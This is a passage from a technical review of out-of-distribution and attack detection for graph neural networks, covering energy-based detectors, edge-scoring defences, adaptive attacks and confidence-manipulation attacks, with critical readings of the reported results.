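The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) lists energy as a common choice of score. It needs only the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that a classifier already produces for its $K$ classes:

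$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

One large output makes the energy very negative. If all the outputs are small, the energy is higher and the detector treats the input as suspicious. Rearranging the softmax formula gives $E = \log p_{\max} - z_{\max}$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest output and $p_{\max}$ its softmax value. Energy therefore depends on the size of the top output, which softmax response ignores. For example, if one node has outputs of 8, 1 and 0 and another has 2, −5 and −6, both get the same softmax values, with 99.9% for the first class. Their energies are about −8 and −2, so an energy detector with a threshold of −5 would refuse the second node, while softmax response would answer both with equal confidence.

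Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, built a detector called GNNSafe on this score. They argue that ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar nodes. One small step of gradient descent on a single node's outputs shows why. If $\eta$ is the size of the step and $y$ the right class, the energy changes by approximately

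$$\Delta E \approx -\eta\Big(p_y - \sum_{k} p_k^2\Big).$$

The bracket is positive whenever the right class already has the highest probability, so training lowers the energy of nodes that the classifier gets right. But the same weights also produce the outputs for unfamiliar nodes, and the argument doesn't rule out that training lowers their energy too.

A harmless change, such as an increase in graph size, can also raise the energy. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) measured the energy on artificial graphs that get larger from the training set to the validation set and again to the test set, and it rose at each stage. A model using a threshold set on the smaller graphs would refuse too many of the larger ones.

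### Averaging scores over neighbours

GNNSafe's second ingredient is to average each node's energy with that of its neighbours. In each round,

$$E_v^{(k)} = \alpha\, E_v^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} E_u^{(k-1)}.$$

Wu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ and two rounds. They reasoned that linked nodes tend to come from the same source, so a node with suspicious neighbours is more suspicious itself.

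They tested this on Cora with three kinds of artificial outlier: a graph with random edges ("structure manipulation"), nodes with random mixtures of existing features ("feature interpolation"), and papers on subjects left out of training ("label leave-out"). They also tested two natural changes. A model trained on the German network of users of the streaming site Twitch had to flag users from the Spanish, French and Russian networks, and one trained on arXiv papers from before 2015 had to flag papers from after 2017.

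On the random graph, softmax response had an AUC of 0.71 and plain energy had 0.72. Averaging the energy over neighbours raised the AUC to 0.88, so nearly all of the improvement over softmax response came from the averaging rather than the energy score.

Averaging helps when a whole region of the graph is unfamiliar, but an attacked node may be the only unusual one among clean neighbours, and averaging can then hide it. If its energy is −2 and its neighbours stay near −8, the first round brings it to −5 and the second to −6.5. With a threshold of −5, the model would refuse the node before averaging but answer it afterwards. An attacker who can choose the target's new neighbours could pick ones with very low energy.

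### NodeSafe and unbounded scores

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, found a different fault in the averaging. Adding the same constant $s$ to all of a node's outputs leaves its softmax values and training loss unchanged but lowers its energy by $s$. Training therefore only partly determines the overall level of the outputs, and nothing limits how extreme the energy can get.

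One extreme node can then distort its neighbours' scores. Suppose an unfamiliar node has an energy of −2 and its three neighbours have energies of −2, −2 and −30. One round of averaging lowers the node's energy to about −6.7, which is again below a threshold of −5.

Their remedy, NodeSafe, adds two penalties to the training loss. Let $\lVert z_v \rVert$ be the length of node $v$'s output vector and $M$ the average length over all nodes. Let $s_v$ be the sum of the node's outputs and $S$ the average sum. The penalties are

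$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{M}\,\text{mean}_v\big(\lVert z_v\rVert - M\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{S}\,\text{mean}_v\big(s_v - S\big)^2.$$

The first penalty pushes all the vectors towards the same length, and the second discourages shifts by a constant. If every vector had length exactly $M$, the energy would satisfy

$$\log K - \frac{M}{\sqrt K} \;\le\; -E \;\le\; \log K + M.$$

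Yang and colleagues give a tighter upper limit on $-E$, $\log K + M/\sqrt K$, but it fails for long vectors. With seven classes and $M = 10$, the limit is 5.7, but a node with one output of 10 and six of 0 has $-E = 10$. The scores are still bounded, but less tightly than the paper states. The penalties also act only during training, so a node altered later may have an output vector of a length other than $M$.

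The usual measure in these papers is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar nodes that the model accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Despite its name (false positive rate), it is a miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%, because the papers count familiar nodes as the "positives".

For structure manipulation, Yang and colleagues report that NodeSafe had a lower average miss rate than GNNSafe across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. This miss rate fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, a drop of 28.4 percentage points. When both methods also trained on example outliers, it fell from 52.9% to 30.2%, a drop of 22.7 points. Even the best version still answered for almost a third of the nodes in a graph with random edges.

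Most of the benefit came from the penalty on length. Without it, NodeSafe's average AUC on Cora dropped from 0.94 to 0.69, well below GNNSafe's 0.91, so the other penalty made detection worse when used alone. One possible reason is the division by $S$. Nothing keeps the average sum positive, and if it turns negative, the penalty rewards spread instead of discouraging it. The gains also varied widely between datasets. On the Russian Twitch network, NodeSafe missed 90% of the unfamiliar users, while GNNSafe missed 44%.

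The 2025 survey also describes GeoEnergy, which corrects the scale of each class's weights after training, so it can be added to an existing model without retraining.

### GOLD's synthetic outliers

Example outliers help a detector, but the owner may have none, or only ones that don't resemble those the model will receive. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial outliers instead. Training alternates between two steps. First, a generative model learns to imitate the vectors that the GNN computes for familiar nodes. Then the GNN and a small detector network learn to give real vectors low energy and imitations high energy. Because this changes the GNN, the generative model has to learn to imitate its vectors again, which keeps the artificial outliers close to the real data.

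The paper calls this process adversarial because the two steps work against each other, but its tests involve no attacks. They use the same datasets and outliers as the GNNSafe experiments. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate for versions trained without real outliers.

| Unfamiliar nodes | Energy alone | GNNSafe | NodeSafe | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random edges | 89% | 73% | 26% | 22% |
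| Cora, mixed features | 66% | 39% | 23% | 14% |
| Cora, new subjects | 41% | 31% | 29% | 17% |
| Twitch, other countries | 92% | 76% | 47% | 2% |
| arXiv, later papers | 91% | 87% | 84% | 81% |

When Wang and colleagues trained the generative model only once instead of alternating, the average miss rate on Cora was 46% rather than 18%. GOLD's classifier was two to three percentage points less accurate than GNNSafe's on Twitch and arXiv.

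A side experiment in the GOLD paper shows how unreliable energy can be. A version trained with only the standard penalty, which pushes apart the energies of real nodes and artificial outliers, had an AUC of 0.10 on Cora with mixed features. The unfamiliar nodes nearly always had lower energy than the familiar ones, so a model that refused to answer on high-energy nodes would have refused on the wrong ones. With all of GOLD's penalties, the AUC was 0.97.

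The last row of the table is the most sobering because it covers a change that any long-running system would face. After two years of progress on artificial outliers, the best of these detectors still accepts four out of five papers from the later period. Yang and colleagues suggest that the old and new papers have similar energies. Many of the new papers may also be easy to classify correctly, in which case accepting them does no harm. The miss rate counts every unfamiliar node that the detector accepts, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

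### Random edges and adversarial edges

Of these tests, the random-edge test most resembles an attack, but it is still very different from one. The artificial Cora graph keeps none of the real citation structure and has about 37% fewer edges than the original. Nettack changes a few well-chosen edges near one paper and leaves thousands of others unchanged. A wholly random graph more closely resembles the made-up queries of someone trying to copy a model.

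Edges that an attacker chooses do leave some traces. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) analysed which edges three fixed attacks tend to change. One of them, GradArgmax, changes the edges for which the gradient of the classifier's loss is largest. In their analysis, this gradient is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, so joining two nodes of degree 2 has about five times the effect of joining two nodes of degree 10. The other two attacks, Nettack and the meta attack (which changes edges throughout the graph to lower overall accuracy), also tend to pick nodes with few edges, and to give the target more neighbours in common with other nodes.

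They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to distinguish attacked nodes from clean ones, using 17 measurements of a node and its surroundings. The most useful measurement alone gave an accuracy above 75% for Nettack, around 90% for the meta attack and up to 98% for GradArgmax. The forest also identified which attack had been used, with an AUC above 0.92.

These are good results against attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector. But unlike GNNSafe, the forest was trained on examples of the same attacks it was tested on, so the figures don't show how well it would detect a new one. Nettack, which has explicit rules for staying inconspicuous, was the hardest to detect.

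### How EDoG scores edges

*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder task of finding the edges that an attacker added using only the altered graph, with no clean copy and no examples of attacks. Its detector combines three methods.

The first is link prediction. A model learns which pairs of nodes are likely to have an edge between them, using a GCN's node vectors and simple measurements such as the number of shared neighbours. An existing edge is suspicious if the model gives it a low probability.

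The second is a graph generator, which learns to rebuild small pieces of the graph by adding edges one at a time. Each piece is one node and everything within two steps of it. An attacker adds few edges, so more than 99% of the pieces contain none of them after a one-edge attack, and more than 90% contain none after the larger attacks. The generator therefore learns mostly normal patterns and gives adversarial edges a low probability. One version first discards the half of the edges that link prediction scores as most suspicious, so that fewer training pieces contain adversarial edges.

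Both methods can fail when an attacker attaches many edges to one node. A paper with three neighbours in one subject looks odd if it gains one neighbour in another subject, but if it gains three, the new neighbours make each other look plausible. The averaging classifier in the earlier example had a similar weakness, since enough false neighbours made it confident in the wrong class.

The third method, outlier detection, looks for this kind of mixed neighbourhood. It measures how many classes occur among a node's neighbours and how evenly they are spread, using a GNN's predictions where the true labels are unknown. A standard outlier detector then flags edges whose end nodes have unusual values. EDoG averages the scores from all three methods, but leaves out outlier detection when the two end nodes have six or fewer edges in total.

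### How well EDoG works against fixed attacks

The tests used Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of transaction rules. Xu and colleagues compared EDoG with the Katz index, an older measure that counts the routes between two nodes and gives short routes more weight. These are the average AUCs over the three graphs when the detector had no information about the type of attack:

| Attack | Katz index | EDoG |
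|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Several edges attached to the target | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Several edges elsewhere in the graph | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Meta attack, up to 5% extra edges | 0.70 | 0.73 |

According to the paper's abstract, EDoG's AUC is above 0.8 against four attacks, but by these averages it reached that level against only two. Its scores also varied widely between graphs. Against the meta attack, EDoG scored 0.97 on the transaction rules, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, which is barely better than guessing.

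Xu and colleagues highlight an AUC above 0.9, but only outlier detection reached it, and only for attacks that attach several edges to a target with more than ten neighbours. The AUC was 0.91 on Cora, about 0.92 on Citeseer and 0.98 on the transaction rules, with eight to ten targets per graph. To get these figures, the defender has to know the type of attack and choose the method to match. For Citeseer targets with five neighbours or fewer, the AUC was only 0.60, even with the method the team recommends for them. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with few neighbours are also the easiest to attack, so this detector works best where an attack is least likely to succeed.

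A detector whose AUC looks high can also leave a reviewer with many clean edges to check. When an attacker adds a single edge to Cora, EDoG's AUC is 0.91, so on average 9% of the clean edges, almost 500 of Cora's 5,429 citations, look more suspicious than the false one.

EDoG also does not refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a defender could set a threshold on the edge scores or inspect the edges with the worst scores first. The defender could then delete the flagged edges, which would be a repair, or refuse to label the nodes they touch. Refusing would turn a small false-alarm rate on edges into a larger one on nodes. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean edges, independently, a clean paper with four edges, the average in Cora, has a 19% chance of touching at least one flagged edge. The chance of a wrongful refusal is higher if the model also refuses because of flagged edges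 two steps away, which can affect a two-layer GCN's answer too.

Another experiment tested edges added at random, with no aim of causing an error. The older detectors flagged these edges as malicious, but EDoG mostly did not. This is an advantage for EDoG's purpose, but it also means that a detector's results on random edges are a poor guide to its results on adversarial ones.

### EDoG's adaptive test

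Xu and colleagues also tested EDoG against an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker uses EDoG to score every pair of nodes in the clean graph, then adds edges only for pairs in the least suspicious 25%.

The restriction cut the attacks' success rate by more than half in most of the tests. With one added edge, the rate fell from 47.5% to 7% on Cora and from 24.6% to 14.6% on the transaction rules. The team concludes that EDoG is difficult to bypass.

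The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The success rate measures how often the classifier gives the wrong label, and the team reports no AUC for the edges that the adaptive attacker added. The results therefore show that trying to stay inconspicuous makes the attacker succeed less often, but not how many of the remaining attacks EDoG would catch. The team also points out that the scores change as edges are added, which this attacker ignores. A better attacker would rescore the graph after each edge and weigh damage against suspicion, instead of ruling out three quarters of the pairs in advance. And a 7% success rate may be enough for a fraudster who can choose among many accounts to attack.

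### When attacks are rare

All of these tests contain far more outliers or attacks than most systems would encounter. The random-edge test on Cora has 2,708 unfamiliar nodes and 1,000 familiar ones. Wang and colleagues note that AUC can overstate a detector's performance when outliers are rare.

In the earlier example with 10 attacked graphs among 10,000, a false alarm rate of 5% meant refusing about 500 clean graphs. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the graphs are attacked, the detector catches a share $t$ of those, and the false alarm rate is $a$, then the share of refusals that are attacks is

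$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Even if the detector catches all ten, this is only 2%. With the miss rates from Cora's random-edge test, GNNSafe would catch about three of the ten and NodeSafe about seven, but both models would still refuse the same 500 clean graphs. NodeSafe would therefore refuse about 67 clean graphs for each error it prevents. A bank might accept that if each refusal means a short manual check and each missed fraud is expensive, but a service that has to answer most requests immediately probably couldn't.

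A lower false alarm rate helps much more, at least on paper:

| False alarm rate | Clean graphs refused | Share of refusals that are attacks, if all ten are caught | Clean held-out graphs needed for ten to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2% | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 10,000 |

Allowing fewer false alarms means raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. The increase is hard to predict from these experiments, because FPR95 describes only the 5% setting and AUC averages over all settings, including many that nobody would use. Setting the threshold also takes more clean data, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be only half a node among the 500 held-out nodes of the earlier example.

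Attackers may also try more than once. If a detector misses 26% of attacked graphs, as NodeSafe did with random edges on Cora, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about four attempts on average to get past it. Even if the attempts aren't independent, repeated attempts are a problem because the attacker learns from each refusal which kind of graph to avoid.

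## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

The strictest tests assume that the attacker already knows the classifier, the detector, the threshold and usually the data, and so doesn't need to learn from refusals. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand those who know less.

The tests of *AbstainGNN* and of the NCwR model by Bhaskar and colleagues included no attacks, so the closest evidence comes from retests of defences that always answer, from attacks on confidence scores, and from detectors whose alarms could trigger a refusal.

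### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

Let $\Phi$ be the set of all altered graphs within the attacker's budget. The accuracy that a defended model $f$ can guarantee is its accuracy on the worst graph in that set:

$$\min_{A' \in \Phi} \text{accuracy}(f, A').$$

$\Phi$ contains too many graphs to check them all. The largest connected part of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so there are about three million pairs of nodes between which an attacker could add or remove an edge. Changing just two of these pairs can produce almost five trillion different graphs. An attack finds one bad graph, which may not be the worst, so the defence's accuracy on that graph is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

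With a fixed attack, that limit can be very loose, because the attack searches for the graph that most harms some other model, usually a plain GCN. If a defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes and the attack happens to add such edges, accuracy barely falls, even though other edges within the same budget might have done far more damage.

Researchers ran such tests on image models earlier. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, recall that Carlini and Wagner easily got past ten methods for detecting attacks, and that another team then broke seven of nine further defences. The ten detectors are the closer precedent for refusal, since a model would refuse when a detector flagged an attack.

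### Seven popular defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published GNN defences by method and chose seven, usually the most cited of their kind, before running any experiments.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with few features in common |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the edge table with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned-up graph together with the classifier's weights |
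| GRAND | trains on randomly thinned features and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | filters out dissimilar neighbours in every round of message passing |
| RGCN | represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | aggregates neighbours with a smooth version of the median |

None of the seven refuses to answer, so the results bear on refusal only indirectly.

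The attackers had full access to the model, its weights, the data and the defence. Some aimed to lower accuracy across the whole test set and could change up to 15% of all edges. Others aimed at a single paper and could change up to twice as many edges as the paper had. For comparison, the team also attacked a plain GCN and applied the resulting graphs unchanged to the defended models, which is how most earlier studies had tested defences.

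To summarise robustness over many budgets, they compared each model with a network that ignores edges altogether. If $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy when the attacker's budget is $b$, and $a$ is the accuracy of the edge-free network, the measure is proportional to

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to $a$. Beyond that point, the owner would do better to throw the edges away. The team scaled the result so that the edge-free network scores 0 and a model that is always right scores 1.

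On this measure, and a similar one for attacks on single papers, the defences were on average 40% less robust to the adaptive attacks than to the fixed ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as one. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings. SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML, a network related to Cora, was below 24% when the attack changed only 2% of the edges.

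These comparisons are fairly generous to the defences, because the team first retuned each one to better withstand adaptive attacks. They did the same for the plain GCN. Some defences still took little effort to break. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

Several of the seven defences rely on a score that separates suspicious edges from normal ones. A refusing model could use such a score, for example by withholding its answer wherever Jaccard-GCN would delete an edge. An attacker who added only edges that pass that filter would then cause no refusals, and the model would answer using the false edges. The experiments don't include this variant.

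Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but they warn that passing it proves little. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs designed specifically to attack it. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also includes attacks optimised directly against the defended models.

### GOOD-AT's edge detectors

In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) agree that a defence built on one hand-picked property, such as feature similarity, is easy to get around, so they propose GOOD-AT, which learns from examples what adversarial edges look like.

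GOOD-AT first trains a GCN on the clean graph and fixes its weights. It then attacks that graph several times, getting a different set of adversarial edges each time. For each set, it trains a small detector network to distinguish those edges from the original ones. For each edge, the detector takes as input the GCN's vectors for the two end nodes and the nodes' raw features. In use, GOOD-AT deletes every edge that at least one detector flags, and the GCN classifies what is left. Like EDoG, GOOD-AT repairs the graph, and its detectors could also be used for refusal.

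The experiments cover more than 25,000 altered graphs. Many come from the collection that Mujkanovic and colleagues released, which contains attacks on other models. Against attacks on already trained models, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the 0-to-1 measure for Cora, whichever model the attack had targeted. A model that never lost accuracy relative to a clean GCN would score 0.61, and the undefended GCN scored as low as 0.32. GOOD-AT's results are strong, but they come from fixed attacks.

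Two further attacks targeted GOOD-AT itself, with full access to its trained detectors. One aimed to do as much damage as possible without triggering any detector. The other traded off damage against the risk of detection. The table gives accuracies on Cora.

| Edges changed | Plain GCN, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, attacker weighs damage against detection | GOOD-AT, attacker avoids all detection |
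|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 76.5% |

GOOD-AT loses some of its advantage against an attacker who knows the defence, but still does much better than an undefended GCN. Differences of a few points mean little here, because in the paper's separate experiment on the number of detectors, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors scores 76.8% accuracy against an ordinary attack on 15% of the edges, almost five points below the figure in the table.

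The last column matters most for refusal. When the detectors miss every false edge, GOOD-AT deletes none of them and works as a plain GCN. A model that refused only when the detectors flagged an edge would answer anyway, and would be wrong about 23% of the time. But the edges that detectors miss also do less harm. Accuracy on the clean graph was about 85%, so avoiding detection reduced the attack's effect on a plain GCN from about 19 percentage points to about nine.

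GOOD-AT's rule for combining detectors also suits deletion better than refusal. If each of 20 detectors independently flagged 1% of clean edges by mistake, the model would delete 18% of the clean edges. A classifier can often stay accurate despite that loss, and in the experiments, accuracy on the clean graph even rose slightly as the number of detectors went from 5 to 20. But a model that refused to label any paper with a flagged edge would refuse 55% of clean papers with four edges.

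### Is a hidden attack always a weak one?

Li and colleagues propose from these results that, in general, the more an adversarial edge differs from normal edges, the more harm it does and the easier it is to detect. An attacker facing an ideal detector would therefore have to choose between doing more harm and avoiding detection.

The averaging model from the first section shows how this could work. Its repair rule deletes edges between nodes whose scores differ by more than 1, so it removes any new neighbour with a score of −1. Neighbours with a score of 0 keep their edges, but adding $k$ of them makes the average $2.4/(3+k)$, which is never negative. The rule gives less protection to nodes near the border between the classes. If the node's own score is 0.2 instead of 1, neighbours with a score of −0.8 also keep their edges, and three of them are enough to make the average negative.

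The trade-off is a hypothesis that Li and colleagues say they haven't proved. EDoG's adaptive test fits it, since attacks that avoided suspicious edges succeeded much less often. But the same pattern would appear if the attacker's search was too weak to find edges that are both harmful and inconspicuous. The defence would then look stronger than it is, which is the mistake that Mujkanovic and colleagues found throughout the field. Li and colleagues also tested only changes to edges, and a detector trained on false edges may be of little use against an attacker who edits features.

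More recent repair methods build on the same idea. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GOOD-AT's detectors to find nodes that touch suspicious edges, then adds a learned correction to those nodes' features. In the threat model of *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), the attacker has the trained edge detector as well as the classifier.

A detector has also performed well in tests with backdoors, a form of poisoning. The attacker plants small groups of nodes, called triggers, in the training graph so that the trained model gives a chosen label to any node attached to a trigger. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) tested a detector called PRAETORIAN against an attacker who had a complete copy of it. The detector still found 86% of the trigger nodes, and the attack's success rate after the defence was zero. The model's accuracy on clean nodes fell from 71.6% to 68.1%.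 Backdoors may be easier to detect than ordinary false edges, because a trigger has to work on many nodes.

Some attackers, however, do well against a detector without knowing anything about it. *Blackknife* (2026) describes an attack on graphs with several types of nodes and edges that sends the model no queries. Against a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, the attack succeeded in 65%, 51% and 45% of cases on three datasets. The detector still lowered the success rate more than either of the other two defences tested, one that prunes edges and one that resists the attack by design.

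### Attacks that change only the confidence

All of the attacks so far aim to produce a wrong label. If a model refuses below a confidence threshold, an attacker can also change only its confidence and leave the label alone.

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on calibrated GCNs, whose confidence values had been adjusted to match how often the model is right. The attacker knew the model's gradients and confidence scores, but could change only edges that touched the target node. The attacker tried to push confidence as far down or up as possible without changing the predicted label. The budget for edge changes ranged from half to twice the average number of neighbours per node.

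On 100 target nodes, the attack lowered confidence by an average of 0.36, while random changes to the targets' edges lowered it by 0.24. Neither changed any labels. Even an unskilled attacker can therefore substantially lower a GNN's confidence in its answer.

The main experiments measure calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy. The paper's appendix defines it class by class. For each class $k$, one sorts the $N$ nodes into groups $B_m^k$ according to the probability that the model gives to that class, and computes

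$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m^k|}{N}\,\Big|\text{acc}(B_m^k) - \text{conf}(B_m^k)\Big|.$$

Here $\text{conf}$ is the average probability in the group and $\text{acc}$ is the share of its nodes whose true class is $k$. The model gives most classes a probability near zero for most nodes, and those entries add little to the sum. The calibration error can therefore be only a few percent even when the top probability, which is compared with the threshold, has changed by much more.

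The next table shows this error, in percent, for five calibration methods. Each cell gives three values in order: on the clean graph, after an attack that lowers confidence, and after one that raises it. Temperature scaling divides all raw outputs by one number. Vector and matrix scaling are more flexible versions of this correction. CaGCN spreads its corrections across neighbouring nodes, and DCGC changes the weights of the edges.

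| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | CaGCN | DCGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.5 / 8.9 / 7.0 | 2.9 / 9.1 / 5.7 | 5.2 / 7.3 / 6.6 | 1.9 / 10.8 / 5.3 | 4.7 / 2.8 / 4.1 |
| Cora ML | 1.6 / 6.9 / 3.3 | 1.6 / 5.9 / 3.1 | 2.3 / 4.9 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 9.5 / 3.3 | 1.8 / 3.0 / 1.8 |
| Pubmed | 5.5 / 13.5 / 6.2 | 4.2 / 14.5 / 7.5 | 1.0 / 13.5 / 4.2 | 13.0 / 15.2 / 8.8 | 5.5 / 6.5 / 4.5 |
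| Citeseer | 4.7 / 10.0 / 4.1 | 4.0 / 8.2 / 6.4 | 3.2 / 8.6 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 5.8 / 3.9 |

Lowering confidence increased the error in 19 of the 20 cases, often to at least two or three times its clean value. Raising confidence increased the error in 13 cases, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in six. The error can fall because GNNs are often under-confident to begin with, so raising their confidence can bring it closer to their accuracy.

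Dang and colleagues also tested four other calibration methods against the lowering attack on the same four datasets, and their errors after the attack ranged from 5.6% to 16.2%. Dang and colleagues recommend DCGC because it was the most resistant of all nine methods. But all nine faced the same general attack, and one designed around DCGC's edge weights might be more effective against it.

### What this means for a confidence threshold

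Suppose a model refuses to label nodes when its confidence is below 0.8. If an attack lowers its confidence on a node from 0.95 by the average 0.36, to 0.59, the model refuses. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model with any threshold above 0.64 refuses every node that loses that much. The predicted label hasn't changed, and it was right for most nodes, so most of these refusals are needless. If the model is right 85% of the time and the attacker picks targets at random, the model would have labelled up to 85% of the attacked nodes correctly.

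An attacker may want the model to refuse needlessly. In an example from the paper, a fraudulent account's fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account as fraudulent, but the bank sends it to manual review instead of blocking it automatically, which gives the fraudster more time and makes the bank pay for the review.

An attack that raises the model's confidence does harm when the model was already wrong. Suppose the model labels a fraudulent account "legitimate" with a confidence of 0.6. This is below the threshold, so the account goes to a person. If an attack raises the confidence to 0.9, the model answers and the wrong label is accepted. Dang and colleagues describe this danger but don't measure how many existing errors an attacker could get accepted.

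In an invented example with numbers close to NCwR's results on Cora, a classifier mislabels 180 of 1,000 papers. With a reject option, it refuses 200 papers, including 95 it would have mislabelled, so it makes 85 errors on 800 answers, an error rate of 10.6%. If an attacker could raise the model's confidence on those 95 papers above the threshold, it would make 180 errors on 895 answers, or 20.1%. That is worse than the 18% error rate of a model that never refuses, because the model would now refuse only papers it would have labelled correctly.

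The paper's theory is unreliable on this point. One of its theorems gives the calibration error that results when an attacker raises every confidence to 100%:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{(K-2)\,\text{acc} + 1}{K},$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the model's accuracy. Dang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable. But a model that is always right and always 100% confident is perfectly calibrated, whereas the formula gives it an error of 6/7 when there are seven classes. The proof counts correct predictions of other classes as if they belonged to class $k$. With that corrected, the error is $2(1-\text{acc})/K$, which shrinks as accuracy rises. So a better classifier does offer some protection against raised confidence, since it leaves the attacker fewer errors to get accepted. For lowered confidence the paper's conclusion is more plausible, because an accurate model has more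 right answers to lose.

Recalibrating the model would not reliably solve the problem, because temperature scaling applies one correction to the whole graph, while the attacker raises or lowers the model's confidence in individual nodes relative to the rest. Checking accuracy on labelled nodes wouldn't reveal the attack, since no predicted label changes. A sudden rise in refusals would be easier to notice, at least if the attacker targets many nodes at once.

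### Detection in graph foundation models

The best adaptive results for a detector come from *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, July 2026). The paper studies six graph foundation models, which are trained once and then used on many different graphs: OpenGraph, AnyGraph, GraphAny, OFA, ZeroG and GFT. Each one converts any input graph into a common internal format before it makes a prediction. The attacks took place at test time, and the paper measures their success as the relative fall in accuracy (or in a similar score for AnyGraph, which predicts edges). For example, a fall in accuracy from 79% to about 50% is a success of 0.37.

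The team first tried to make the models resist attack, but no hardening method worked well. On GraphAny, rescaling the internal values to a standard range cut attack success from 0.38 to 0.11, but success rose to 0.39 once the attacker took the rescaling into account. Averaging predictions over random noise reduced it to 0.19, and an adaptive attacker brought it back up to 0.31. On GFT, the noise raised the success of even a fixed attack from 0.49 to 0.68. Simplifying the edge table, as in SVD-GCN, lowered OpenGraph's accuracy on clean Citeseer data by 19 points.

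Detection worked better. Kumar and Mishra recorded the internal representations $s$ of clean inputs, and computed their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the values vary together. The detector then scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the clean ones:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

This is the ordinary distance from the average, except that a deviation counts for more in directions where clean inputs hardly vary. It needs no examples of attacks.

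Against fixed attacks, the AUC was 1.00 on GraphAny and GFT, and the test caught every attacked input at a false alarm rate of 5%. On ZeroG, the AUC was 0.66, and the test caught 8% of attacked inputs at the same false alarm rate, where random refusal would catch 5%. The paper's explanation is that clean data varies in about three to five effective directions in GraphAny and GFT, compared with 73 in ZeroG. The more directions clean inputs vary in, the easier it is for an attacked input to look normal. The best detectors for OpenGraph and AnyGraph reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.67.

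The adaptive attacker tried to keep representations close to the clean ones. The paper's text and its summary table seem to disagree about how GraphAny fared. The table gives an AUC of 0.74, while the text describes an attacker who brings the detector close to guessing. The supplement resolves this by listing results for different weights on staying hidden:

| Weight on staying hidden | GraphAny: attack success | GraphAny: AUC | GFT: attack success | GFT: AUC |
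|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Lowest | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Highest | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The 0.74 in the summary table comes from the bottom row, where the attack has almost no effect. The attacker in the second row is more dangerous, bringing the detector's AUC down to 0.54 while still having a success of 0.12. On GraphAny, then, an adaptive attacker can evade the detector, but only by giving up two thirds of the damage. The study tested no settings between the first two rows, so one in that gap might do more harm and still often escape detection.

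The AUC rises again further down because an attacker that strongly favours normal-looking representations can make its inputs too typical. Kumar and Mishra used a two-sided test, which flags these inputs as well as unusual ones. The same effect may explain why the adaptive attack on ZeroG was easier to detect (0.92) than the fixed one (0.66). An attacker who knows the defence can still use the fixed attack, so the 0.92 does not show that ZeroG is safer against adaptive attackers.

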